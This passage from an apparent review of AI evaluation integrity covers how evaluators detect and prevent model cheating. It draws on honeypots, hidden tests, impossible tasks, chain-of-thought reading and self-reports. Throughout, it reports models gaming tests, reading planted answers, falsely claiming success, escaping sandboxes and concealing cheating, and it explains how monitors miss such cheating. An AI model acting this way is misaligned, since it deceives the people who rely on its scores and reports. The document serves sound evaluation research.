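The model originally scored 87%. If 63% of its passes used a retrieved fix, those runs contributed about 55 points of that score and honest passes contributed the other 32. Without the shortcut, the model scored 73%, so it seems to have solved about three-quarters of the tasks for which it had previously looked up the answer. Counting cheating as failure, as METR does by default, would have given a score of 32%, which understates what the model could do by much more than the original score overstated it.

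This calculation assumes that closing the routes had no other effect. Blocking the internet may also have removed legitimate help, in which case the model's ability without cheating is somewhat higher than 73%. Cursor also has a commercial interest, since it offers its own coding model, Composer 2.5. But that model's score dropped even further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, and Cursor published the result.

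*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original score and reports whether it passes four checks. The first reruns the grader on the saved work, and the second traces where the answer came from. The third compares the agent's claim of success with the actual result, and the fourth repeats the task five times to see whether the result is stable. Language models label some of the evidence by majority vote, but fixed rules produce the verdicts.

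On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, only 19 of 84 recorded passes cleared all four checks. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line, 76 of 180 did. The rejected passes did not necessarily involve cheating. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason for rejection was that the model didn't pass every time, which can happen without cheating when a task is at the limit of the model's ability.

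The check on where answers came from is the most relevant to cheating. For each value in a correct answer, it looks for a command that produced the value or a source the agent was meant to read. If it finds neither, the agent may have made the value up or copied it. On Agents' Last Exam, this check marked 10.3% of Claude Opus 5's runs and 50.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's as gamed, counting runs that didn't pass. Among runs recorded as passes, it marked one of Opus's 22 and ten of Sol's 21.

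Sediqin and colleagues read all 49 of Sol's gamed runs and all 14 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, and agreed with every verdict. The check seems to raise few false alarms, at least for those models, but it can miss a lot. When the researchers inserted the correct answer into runs that had looked clean, the check caught 36 of 38 cases in which nothing in the run accounted for the value, but only two of 45 in which code the agent had run wrote the value. A model that learned to use code to write copied answers would get past the check almost every time.

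### Why the rates can't be ranked

Each study counted something different, so differences between these percentages are not good evidence that some benchmarks or models are far more prone to cheating than others.

| Source | What it counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Runs with any attempt to cheat | Each model's runs | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| Hamin and Edelman | Passes obtained by cheating | All runs by all models on a benchmark | 0.1% to 4.8% |
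| Jain | Passes that used a retrieved fix | One model's passes | 63% |
| Sediqin and colleagues | Answers with no traceable source | 97 tasks per model | 10.3% to 50.5% |

The same transcripts can make cheating look very rare or routine, depending on whether evaluators count successes or attempts. On Cybench, CAISI found that cheating produced a pass in 0.3% of runs. But every model it examined had tried to guess the flag on at least one exercise, and some did so in most of their runs, though none of the guesses worked.

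The rate also depends on the denominator. Cursor's 63% is a share of passes, and it would be about 55% as a share of all runs. CAISI's figures combine many models, including older ones that may have been less able to find answers online, so they would be lower than a figure for the model that cheated most, even if everything else were the same.

The studies also apply different rules. AISI and CAISI define cheating differently, and the other two studies use neither definition. Jain's auditor checked only whether the model had retrieved the known fix. Sediqin and colleagues say that a "gamed" verdict means they found no computation behind the answer, not that the model meant to cheat.

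Comparisons within one study are safer, because the tasks, rules and monitor are the same for every model. Even then, the monitor may be better at catching cheating by some models than by others. This is a concern in the AISI study, where the monitor had much less reasoning to read for some models than for others.

### Reading the chain of thought

A model's chain of thought can clarify an ambiguous action. If a model opens a file that contains the answer, its reasoning may show whether it was looking for the answer or found it by accident. In some cases the evidence is plainer: AISI saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it anyway.

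AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning with the cheating action in 87% of its cases. This model sets how much it reasons before each action and often doesn't reason at all. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the reasoning showed no sign of anything unauthorised in 40% of cases. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this comparison because it didn't have full access to their reasoning.

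Someone who read only the chain of thought would therefore have caught at most 60% of Sol's detected cheating and 13% of Opus 4.7's. Opus 4.7 would have looked far more honest than Sol, although its rate of attempted cheating was only slightly lower.

The share of cheating that leaves no sign in the reasoning may be even higher than these figures suggest. AISI could calculate it only for cases its monitor caught, and the monitor reads the reasoning as well as the actions. Cheating is easier to catch when the reasoning reveals it, so the missed cases probably include a larger share with no such sign.

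Reading the reasoning can also produce false alarms, since models sometimes consider a forbidden shortcut and decide against it. A reviewer has to check what the model did next. If developers penalise models for admitting in their reasoning that they are cheating, the models may learn to keep cheating without admitting it.

For now, the chain of thought is most useful as supporting evidence. A case is about as clear as it can be when the model writes an explicit plan to cheat and then carries it out. The lack of such a plan is weak evidence of honesty, and it isn't evidence if the model wrote no reasoning.

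### Asking the model

Asking the model is the easiest check, because it takes only one question at the end of each run. The model may also be able to explain actions that a reader of the transcript can't. But when AISI asked models whether they had taken any suspicious or prohibited actions, the models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

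Some of these answers may have been sincere. When models acknowledged an action that AISI counted as cheating, they often said that the task allowed it, and AISI accepts that they may have misunderstood the rules. Such answers can help evaluators find unclear instructions, since several models misreading the same instruction suggests that it is unclear. But an honest model will still deny cheating if it believes it did nothing wrong.

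A denial is therefore much weaker evidence than an admission. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs, admits it in 50 of them, and never confesses to something it didn't do. Every admission is then correct. The model denies cheating in the other 950 runs, and 50 of those denials are false, so a denial lowers the chance that it cheated from 10% to about 5%.

Models also misreport their work without being asked. Sediqin and colleagues regraded agents' work on the 97 tasks in Agents' Last Exam where this was possible, and compared the results with the agents' final messages. They confirmed 17 false claims of success by Claude Opus 5 and 55 by Claude Sonnet 4.6. About half of Sonnet's were milder overclaims that weren't tied to a specific defect. The researchers don't assume that the agents knew their claims were false. They also searched the transcripts for admissions of copying or making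 up an answer, and found very few.

Giving the model's account to an LLM monitor doesn't solve the problem. Sediqin and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models tried to identify false claims of success. The best scored no more than 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, partly because confident wording swayed the models. A monitor probably does better if it examines the actions and results before reading the model's account.

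### Could developers train models to confess?

In December 2025 OpenAI proposed addressing weak self-reports by training models to confess. This approach would treat honest reporting as a skill that training can improve, separately from whether the model behaves well during the task.

If admitting to cheating lowers a model's score for the task, the model will learn to keep quiet. If every admission earns a reward, the model may learn to confess to things it hasn't done. The developer therefore has to reward confessions for being accurate and leave the task score unchanged. A model that cheated could then keep the reward for cheating and still earn more by admitting it than by hiding it.

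To reward accuracy, though, the developer needs to know what happened in the training runs. It can find this out for tasks with planted shortcuts or known loopholes, but when cheating goes undetected, the training might reward a false denial as though it were true. A model trained this way could become very good at confessing to familiar kinds of cheating without getting any better at reporting new ones.

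Evaluators would need two error rates to judge the method. The first is the share of cheating runs in which the model doesn't confess. A developer could make this rate look much smaller by dividing by all runs instead. If a model cheats in 10% of runs and hides it in half of those, only 5% of all runs contain hidden cheating, but the model still fails to confess in 50% of the runs in which it cheats. The second is the share of honest runs in which the model confesses anyway, because false confessions take up reviewers' time just as a monitor's false alarms do.

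AISI's study doesn't show whether confession training works. The models it tested included three from OpenAI, but AISI doesn't say whether any of them had been trained to confess. To test the training, evaluators could put the same question to versions of a model with and without it, after runs in which they already knew whether each version had cheated.

Even imperfect confessions could help if they revealed cheating that monitors miss. Suppose a monitor misses ten of 100 instances of cheating and the model confesses to 80% of its cheating. If the confessions are independent of the monitor's misses, about two instances go undetected. But a model is least likely to confess when it doesn't regard an action as cheating, and a monitor built from a similar model may make the same mistake. In the worst case, the model confesses to none of the ten instances the monitor missed, so asking it reveals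 no additional cheating.

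## Can a test be built so that cheating shows?

Evaluators who look for cheating by reading transcripts have to guess how much they missed. Test designers can reduce the guesswork by designing the test so that cheating leaves a known trace. They can keep some of the checks secret, set a task that a model can pass only by cheating, or plant a shortcut and record which models use it.

### Checks the model can't see

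Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists, and it can see the five lists the grader will use. It could store the five sorted lists in the program and pass without writing any sorting code. A held-out test, which uses lists the model never saw, would expose this.

*EvilGenie* compared held-out tests with two other methods of detecting cheating on 154 hard programming problems. Three coding agents, running GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each worked in a folder containing the problem, some of its tests and the program that ran them, and could edit all of these files. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents. They also recorded any changes to the test files and had language models judge each finished program. People then reviewed whatever any of the three methods flagged.

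Fourteen programs passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Reviewers classified seven as reward hacking and three as heuristics, meaning partial solutions that work in many cases. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or overlooked an unusual case. Going by the paper's tables, about half of the confirmed reward hacks didn't fit the pattern of passing the visible tests and failing a hidden one. Some passed the hidden tests too, and others failed even the visible ones because the agent had stored only a few of the answers.

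Watching the test files revealed little. Only Gemini changed them, and it mostly deleted them after its solution had passed, apparently to tidy up. It once edited the testing program and removed the time limit, but the solution it submitted was correct.

The language model judges did best. On clearly specified problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and had no known misses. However, people checked only the flagged programs and a sample of the rest, so the study would have counted any cheating that got past all three methods as honest work. The study also had only 12 true cases, in programs short enough for a judge to read in full.

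Hidden tests are better at keeping a score accurate than at identifying cheats. On the clearly specified problems, only one reward-hacked program passed all the hidden tests, and that program, written by Gemini, was correct. An evaluator who required a pass on the hidden tests would have got nearly the right score without knowing which models had cheated. The main exception was heuristics, because three of Claude's passed every test even though they weren't general solutions.

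Hidden tests protect against grader gaming but not against solution contamination. A model that copies the published solution submits a correct program, which passes the hidden tests too.

### Held-out tests on long projects

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, applied the idea to 30 much larger projects. The smallest is a program of about 1,500 lines that reads a common data format, and the largest is the core of an operating system, at about 110,000 lines. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in one query. The written specification already requires such combinations. The measure is simple:

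gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests on most projects, but the gap tended to grow with project size. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. Project size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, so it is a rough predictor.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap (points) | What went wrong |
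|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler by OpenAI's Codex | 97% | 0% | 97 | It looked up stored answers |
| Earlier compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 | It was a genuine but incomplete attempt |
| A database | 100% | 35% | 65 | Its features didn't work together |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 | It accepted invalid programs |

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but they also report that deliberate exploits were rare. The agent that built the database wrote each feature separately and never made them work together. That is poor engineering, but they say the agent wasn't deliberately gaming the tests. Claude's C Compiler is even further from cheating, because its developers built it under human supervision using a different set of tests, and it was never meant for this benchmark. The gap therefore measures how much the visible score overstates the quality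 of the work. That matters to anyone who plans to use the software, but an evaluator who treated every gap as cheating would accuse many models that hadn't cheated.

The two compilers from the same run also show how an evaluator's own software can favour cheating. The agent worked inside a search program that kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests. It had a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines and replaced it with the table of stored answers.

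Showing the agent more demanding tests didn't reliably solve the problem. When the researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap on a database task fell from 35 points to 9, but on the C compiler it rose by 25 points. Evaluators who reveal hidden tests to improve the work also need new hidden tests to measure it.

### Tasks that no honest model can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes existing programming tasks and alters the tests to contradict the instructions. One version changes a single expected answer, so that a function that should return 2 has to return 3 to pass. The other adds a test that contradicts an existing one, so that no consistent program can pass both. The instructions tell the model not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if it finds a flawed one. A model that followed these instructions would score zero.

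The researchers used a language model to alter the tasks, so some might still have been solvable. For the tasks based on SWE-bench, they ran the original correct fix and an empty patch against the new tests, and discarded any task that either one passed. This left 349 tasks.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of shorter, self-contained problems with one altered answer. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected result.

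Because every pass broke the instructions, Zhong and colleagues could also measure how much cheating an LLM monitor misses. Two Claude models caught 86–89% of the cheating on the shorter problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one missed case, the tested model justified code that broke the instructions as necessary for compatibility with older software, and the monitor accepted this. The near-perfect judges in *EvilGenie* read short programs, so their results probably don't apply to large projects.

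A good objection to treating every pass as cheating is that a programmer who finds an obviously wrong test may fix it, and many employers would be pleased. *EvilGenie* points out that many of the cases in *ImpossibleBench* were like this, especially among models from companies other than OpenAI. On the contradictory tasks, over 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder was changing the tests.

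The instructions are a partial answer, since they forbade exactly this. Code that recognises a particular test and gives it a special answer is also hard to see as a repair. But a pass rate doesn't distinguish a model that fixed a test and said so from one that hid what it did, and the second is much more worrying.

A chess experiment in *CheatBench* suggests that an obviously impossible goal can itself produce cheating. In the original prompt, the evaluators said they wanted to measure the model's ability to beat the best chess programs, which no language model can do through its own play. With that prompt, GPT-6 Astra used a chess engine in the test environment in 90% of games and Claude Fable 5.1 in 30%. The researchers counted this as cheating, although it was unclear whether models were allowed to use the engine. When they changed one sentence to say they were measuring chess ability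 "with other players", the rates fell to 15% and 0%. There were only 20 games in each condition, but the difference for Astra is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

*ImpossibleBench* is also becoming less useful for comparing models. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran it on four newer models, which cheated on 78–100% of the impossible tasks. The same models cheated on at most 2% of the tasks in *EvilGenie*. When every model scores near the top or bottom of the scale, an evaluator learns little about which is more honest.

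### Planted opportunities

A honeypot is an opportunity to cheat that evaluators plant to record which models take it. *CheatBench*, published in September 2026 by the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, uses honeypots in most of its ten categories, which range from mathematical research to board games. It follows three design principles.

The task must make clear that the user expects honest work, but it need not list everything the model may not do. A job applicant knows without being told not to submit another candidate's answer. The researchers avoid explicit bans because these would turn the task into a test of following instructions and hint that someone was checking.

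The test must also not penalise ordinary exploration. A model that looks through its working folder may come across a clue to the answer, and the benchmark measures what the model does next. Finally, success must appear possible, so that the model doesn't conclude that the task is broken and try to repair it.

In one environment, the model gets a photograph and has to identify where it was taken. The prompt describes a tournament in which players use visual clues and geographic knowledge. The model can submit coordinates to a checking program any number of times, but the program returns only whether the guess is close enough. Information in the image file gives the location of another file, which contains the reference coordinates. Noticing this information doesn't count as cheating, but trying to open or use the second file does.

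The checking program accepts guesses within 25 kilometres of a randomly chosen point rather than the photograph's real location, so a model that works out the real location will almost certainly fail. The model then has to decide whether to keep trying, give up or open the file. From the published figures, Claude Opus 5.5 seems not to have cheated in any of its 20 runs, whereas Grok 4.7 cheated in every run.

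Like *ImpossibleBench*, this environment requires a result that can't be achieved honestly, but the model has no obvious way to detect that. The design lets evaluators see clearly how models behave when honest work keeps failing. It doesn't measure how often the same models would cheat on tasks they could solve.

In most of *CheatBench*'s ten categories, an LLM judge or an automatic classifier decides whether each run included an attempt to cheat. The overall rate is the average of the ten category scores. Opus 5.5 had the lowest, 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 the highest, 77.9%. Fable 5.1 scored 46% and Astra 47%. These figures are only roughly percentages of runs, because one category measures how far a model's estimates shift towards the user's opinion.

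Opus 5.5 cheated 62% of the time in mathematics and averaged under 6% across the other nine categories, so mathematics accounts for more than half of its overall cheating score. The software around the model also affects the score. Muse Spark 1.3, a Meta model, averaged 42% with Meta's own agent software and 97% with a general-purpose alternative.

A low cheating rate can also mean that a model didn't find the honeypot. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than newer models did. They also cheated less often when they found one, so weaker searching doesn't fully explain their lower rates.

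### Does suspicion make models behave?

If models behaved well whenever they suspected a trap, honeypots would make them look more honest than they are. *CheatBench* checked for this by marking runs in which a model said it suspected its honesty was being tested. Models cheated in 74.6% of those runs and in 62.3% of the others.

This doesn't mean that suspicion encourages cheating. A model that searches thoroughly is more likely to find the planted clue, which gives it both a reason to be suspicious and a chance to cheat. The comparison also misses any suspicion the model did not state. The result does rule out a simple pattern in which models say they have spotted a trap and then reliably avoid it.

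Models can also recognise that an action is wrong and still take it. After seven of its designs were rejected in a protein design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submitted work, and opened that work in its next action.

### Detection without a judge

*CheatBench* usually needs a judge to decide what the model was doing. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) needs no judge because the test environment itself records the forbidden action. Its 21 text-based games, including Wordle and Battleship, come with a set of added files that contain planted opportunities to cheat. The software controls everything the model can do, so it can log exactly when the model opens a file containing the answer.

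They tested 12 models on four types of opportunity:

| Planted opportunity | Average rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file containing the answer | 12.7% | 0% to 56.3% |
| Use a bug in the game's rules | 34.8% | 8% to 50% |
| Read the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% to 60% |
| Change what the opponent sees | 3.8% | 0% to 31.4% |

The log reliably records what a model did, but not why. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model may open a file out of curiosity, and that a weak model may use a bug by accident. Accidental use could explain why GPT-5.4-mini never opened an answer file but used a bug in 40% of cases. The prompts included an instruction to follow the rules of the game but didn't mention the other files, so the models had to work out for themselves whether they were allowed to read them.

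Repeated use of a shortcut is better evidence of intent than a single use. When three of the models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier games, a model that had read the answer once almost always did so again.

The researchers could also change a game's difficulty while keeping everything else the same. For example, they made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses. Most models cheated more as the difficulty rose, which supports the view that cheating is more common on hard tasks. In *ImpossibleBench*, however, models cheated more on tasks that had originally been easier. But every task there was impossible, and a model may need to understand a complicated program before it can cheat.

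*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* applies automatic detection to 89 realistic command-line tasks. It adds a folder containing each task's reference solution and tests, as if someone had left them there by mistake, and records any access to them. With no added instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol opened at least one of these files in 34.5% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%.

The note in the folder explains what the files are for but doesn't explicitly forbid opening them. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user it had done so, and offered to redo the work without them. The software recorded this as a hack, just as it would have if the model had concealed what it did. Whether an evaluator should count this as cheating depends on the definition, but reading the tests still compromised the measurement.

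Models often opened the files early. In runs with a general warning against shortcuts, half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of the run. This suggests that models don't cheat only after a long struggle, although they also cheated more on harder tasks in this benchmark.

Automatic detection catches only the use of loopholes that its designers planted. If a model fools the grader another way, the software records an honest run. Roth and colleagues therefore say their method needs an environment with no existing loopholes, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* starts from a version of its tasks that has already had 28 repairs.

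### Removing the opportunity

Evaluators who want to measure a skill would usually rather prevent cheating than count it, and the most direct way is to remove whatever makes it possible. Zhong and colleagues found that completely hiding the tests from models cut cheating almost to zero, but it also lowered their scores on the original, solvable tasks, because programmers legitimately use tests to find their mistakes. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored those scores and stopped models from editing the tests, though they could still write code aimed at particular tests.

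Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also found that agents used fewer exploits in hardened environments, where the designers had closed off shortcuts. According to Zhao and colleagues, the same benchmark found exploit rates of 0.6% before reinforcement learning and 13.9% after it. Hardening therefore helps, but evaluators may have to repeat it as training makes models better at finding the remaining shortcuts.

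Many benchmarks lack even basic protections against cheating. *BenchJack*, an audit of ten benchmarks for agents, got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. A high score on those nine therefore can't establish on its own that a model did the work. The published scores may still be valid, since a loophole affects a score only if a model uses it. Evaluators can run this kind of audit before they test any models, when loopholes are easiest to fix and there are no results to withdraw.

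Loopholes are hardest to close when the task requires the internet. BrowseComp, for example, is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find online. Encrypted copies of the answers are on the web, and the encryption keeps people and training programs from coming across them by accident. Claude Opus 4.6's two successful searches for an answer key, mentioned earlier, were on this benchmark, and Anthropic reported them in March 2026.

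Two successes hardly affect an average score, but every later model can access an answer key that stays online, and those models will probably be better at finding and decoding it. A test of web research needs internet access, so evaluators can't disconnect the model. They can block sites known to hold the answers, though copies may appear elsewhere, or write new questions and keep the answers on a system the model can't reach. Writing new questions is safer but takes more work, and other researchers can't check the results as easily if they can't see the questions.

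### What clear rules achieve

Telling a model not to cheat is easy, but in June 2025 it seemed to have very little effect. METR tried several wordings of the instruction on a task that models often gamed, and found reward hacking in 70 to 95% of runs with each one.

*ImpossibleBench*, published four months later, found that the effect of a stricter prompt depended heavily on the task. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one, which told it to stop and report any flawed test. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, a stricter prompt lowered its cheating rate only from 66% to 54%.

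Newer models seem to respond more to simple reminders, though not all of them do. *CheatBench* gives these overall scores for four models:

| Prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.9% | 47.4% | 46.0% | 36.7% |
| With a request for the model's own work | 79.6% | 4.2% | 16.3% | 22.0% |
| With "Don't cheat!" | 58.9% | 2.8% | 13.1% | 17.0% |

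The contrast with METR's result may mean that some developers have trained their models to take such instructions more seriously. The tasks were also different, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the change is due to the models. The averages also hide exceptions such as Fable 5.1, which cheated in 60% of the mathematics runs even with "Don't cheat!" in the prompt.

More specific rules usually work better. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* tested four levels of instruction. A general warning against unintended solutions reduced Sol's cheating rate from 34.5% to 15.9%, and mentioning a possible information leak reduced it to 5.7%. Sol never opened the files when the instruction forbade opening solutions or tests, or when it named the folder. Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more with the general warning than without it, and still cheated in 16.3% of runs when the prompt told it not to read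 the folder.

An evaluator can write the most effective rule only after finding the loophole, and by then it is better to close the loophole. For loopholes that nobody has found, the evaluator can give only the general warning, which is the weakest. Precise wording can also invite narrow readings. GLM-5.2's prompt, for example, told it not to read the folder's contents, and after running programs from the folder, the model considered whether running them was allowed.

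Letting a model end a task by flagging it for a person may reduce cheating more than adding another prohibition. When Zhong and colleagues gave models this option, GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. The option slightly reduced performance on ordinary tasks, which seems acceptable when an evaluator can't be sure that every task is solvable.

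Whether to include rules depends on what the evaluator is measuring. In a test of skill, clear rules reduce cheating and make the remaining cases easier to classify, so there is little reason to leave them out. In a test of honesty, rules can hide the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure. An evaluator who wants to measure both can run the test with and without the rules, as *CheatBench* did.

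### How far a planted test reaches

Suppose a model takes none of the planted opportunities to cheat in 20 runs. If the runs are independent, its true rate of taking them could still be as high as 14%, because a model that cheats 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of not cheating in any of 20 runs. More runs would narrow this range, but only for that type of opportunity.

Good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence of good behaviour in another. GPT-6 Sol never looked for the existing fix in *CheatBench*'s software tasks, yet it cheated in every creative writing run. Opus 5.5 scored zero for cheating in five categories but 62% in mathematics. Rankings also change between benchmarks. Among the four newer models tested on *ImpossibleBench*, GLM-5.2 cheated least on that benchmark but most on *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*.

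Test designers can plant only the opportunities to cheat that they think of. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox through flaws that nobody knew about, so no honeypot could have measured in advance how willing they were to use those flaws. *CheatBench* therefore warns that a low score shows only that the agent "did not take the opportunities we planted".

A planted test measures how willing a model is to take known opportunities to cheat. The result can help an evaluator decide how closely to examine the model's other work, but it can't show that the other work is clean. If Opus 5.5 gets a surprisingly high score on a different benchmark, the evaluator can't tell from the model's 11% on *CheatBench* whether it cheated this time, and still has to check the runs behind the new score.

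## How can a result be checked when there is no answer key?

Whoever sets a capture-the-flag exercise knows the flag, but nobody has an answer key for a new research finding, such as a claim that a certain way of training a model makes it more honest. Evaluators may find cheating in the transcript, but the finding can be wrong even if they don't, so they also have to check the finished work. A formal proof is the strongest check, but it works for only a few kinds of claim. Repeating the experiment, asking experts and asking other models give less certainty but apply more widely.

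### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof. A small program called the kernel checks the proof and accepts it only if each step follows from the previous ones and a few standard axioms, so the reader doesn't have to trust the author or even read the proof. An agent could try to cheat by adding an axiom of its own or by using Lean's placeholder for unfinished steps, but Lean can list every axiom and placeholder that a proof depends on.

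On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Lean proofs for only about 42% of the main results.

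A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problem, while other coverage credits outside experts.

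Lean's kernel would reject an argument broken by a sign error, so Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, has a point when he says that OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the 722 manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some of the results without a Lean proof will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

### Does the formal statement mean what its author intended?

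Lean's kernel doesn't check whether the theorem stated in Lean is the one the mathematician had in mind. A small translation error can produce a different theorem. For example, if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, 3 minus 5 equals 0, and so does 1 divided by 2. *AIProver* (2026), a system for translating mathematics into Lean, warns its agents about this and tells them not to weaken the statement or add assumptions that make it trivial.

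Such mistakes occur even in carefully built collections. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a public set of open problems written in Lean, calls them misformalizations and notes that it is very hard to state a problem correctly without also proving it. *h1* (2026) audited the collection and found an error in a geometry problem about the smallest area of a triangle. The Lean version allowed negative areas and let the same point count twice. Lean's kernel would accept a proof of that version, but the real problem would still be unsolved.

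*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs along with proofs that they meet a specification. It warns that a rising reward can include cases where the model cheated by in effect changing what it had to prove, and still passed the checks against cheating.

OpenAI's best-known proof also has a mismatch between its paper and its Lean code. The company published both in September, when it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that the Lean code often assumes more than the paper does. In one lemma, for example, the paper bounds the derivatives of one function using those of another, but the Lean version needs one more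 derivative to reach the same bound. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but not by the argument in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale in *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026). ChatGPT drafted the proof and another AI system, Aristotle, formalised it in Lean. The mathematicians noticed a gap in the draft only afterwards. Aristotle had already repaired it, and they had to translate the Lean proof back into ordinary language to find out how. In both cases the theorem seems to be correct, but Lean had not checked the written argument.

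Someone other than the agent should therefore write the formal statement, or at least read it closely. In *LeanMarathon* (2026), the agents had to prove target theorems given to them in a separate file. One of the papers they formalised took 8,513 lines of Lean, but a person can skip nearly all of that and see what was proved by reading the target statements and the definitions behind them. *A Resolution of Erdős Problem 768* (2026) is a good example of what to ask for. Its formal statement matches the theorem in the paper and adds no assumptions, and its proof depends only on Lean's standard axioms, with no placeholders.

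The guarantee is also limited to what the Lean statement includes. One of the October manuscripts gives a counterexample to a conjecture in algebra, and an earlier theorem would imply that the counterexample has a further property. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of the release, notes that the Lean statement doesn't include this property.

Safety researchers can use formal proof for some of their tools, for instance to show that a program which filters an agent's commands never lets a certain kind through. But "this model won't deceive its users" has no agreed formal statement, so a proof checker has nothing to check. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that checkers which are accurate, use few resources and are hard to game exist today only where formal rules settle the question, as in proofs, program execution and games.

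### Repeating the experiment

The best check on a claim about how a model behaves is usually to run the experiment again. Rerunning the agent's own code on its own data exposes invented numbers, but if the code has a flaw, the rerun will repeat the error. In a proper replication, people work from the written description of the method, write new code, collect new data and close any loophole they suspect.

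Each of these changes rules out a different explanation. New data shows whether the result depended on a quirk of the original questions. New code removes bugs and hidden tricks in the agent's program, as long as the replicators don't copy them from the original. Closing the loophole shows how much of the result came from it, as Cursor's rerun of SWE-bench Pro did.

The agent's description of its method has to be complete enough to follow. It helps if the agent wrote it before seeing any results, as Chen and colleagues required, because otherwise the agent can adjust the description to fit whatever worked. A second agent, preferably one built on a different model, can do the replication.

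A failed replication isn't proof of cheating. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported repeating 100 published studies. The original studies reported statistically significant effects in 97% of cases, and the repeats did in 36%. Fraud was not thought to be the main cause. Journals prefer striking results, so published findings include many that were due to chance.

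A replication can also fail because it is too small. Suppose a method really cuts deceptive answers from 20% to 10%. With 50 answers from each version of the model, a standard significance test would detect the difference only about 30% of the time. It takes around 200 answers from each version to detect it 80% of the time.

### Review by people who know the question

Replication misses some faults because they are in the reasoning, not the numbers. Asking someone who has already worked on the same question helps find them.

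For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found two research teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made them public. Kirgis and colleagues gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which couldn't look up the answer because nobody had published it. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain type of model has changed in character.

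Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model access, computing power for experiments and web access. The original authors then graded its paper as they would a conference submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical problem without help, but their judgement was much worse. They tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them within hours, and presented the weak negative results as findings. One agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". An agent looking for deception could make the same mistake if it tried a few times to provoke deception, failed, and reported that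 the model is honest.

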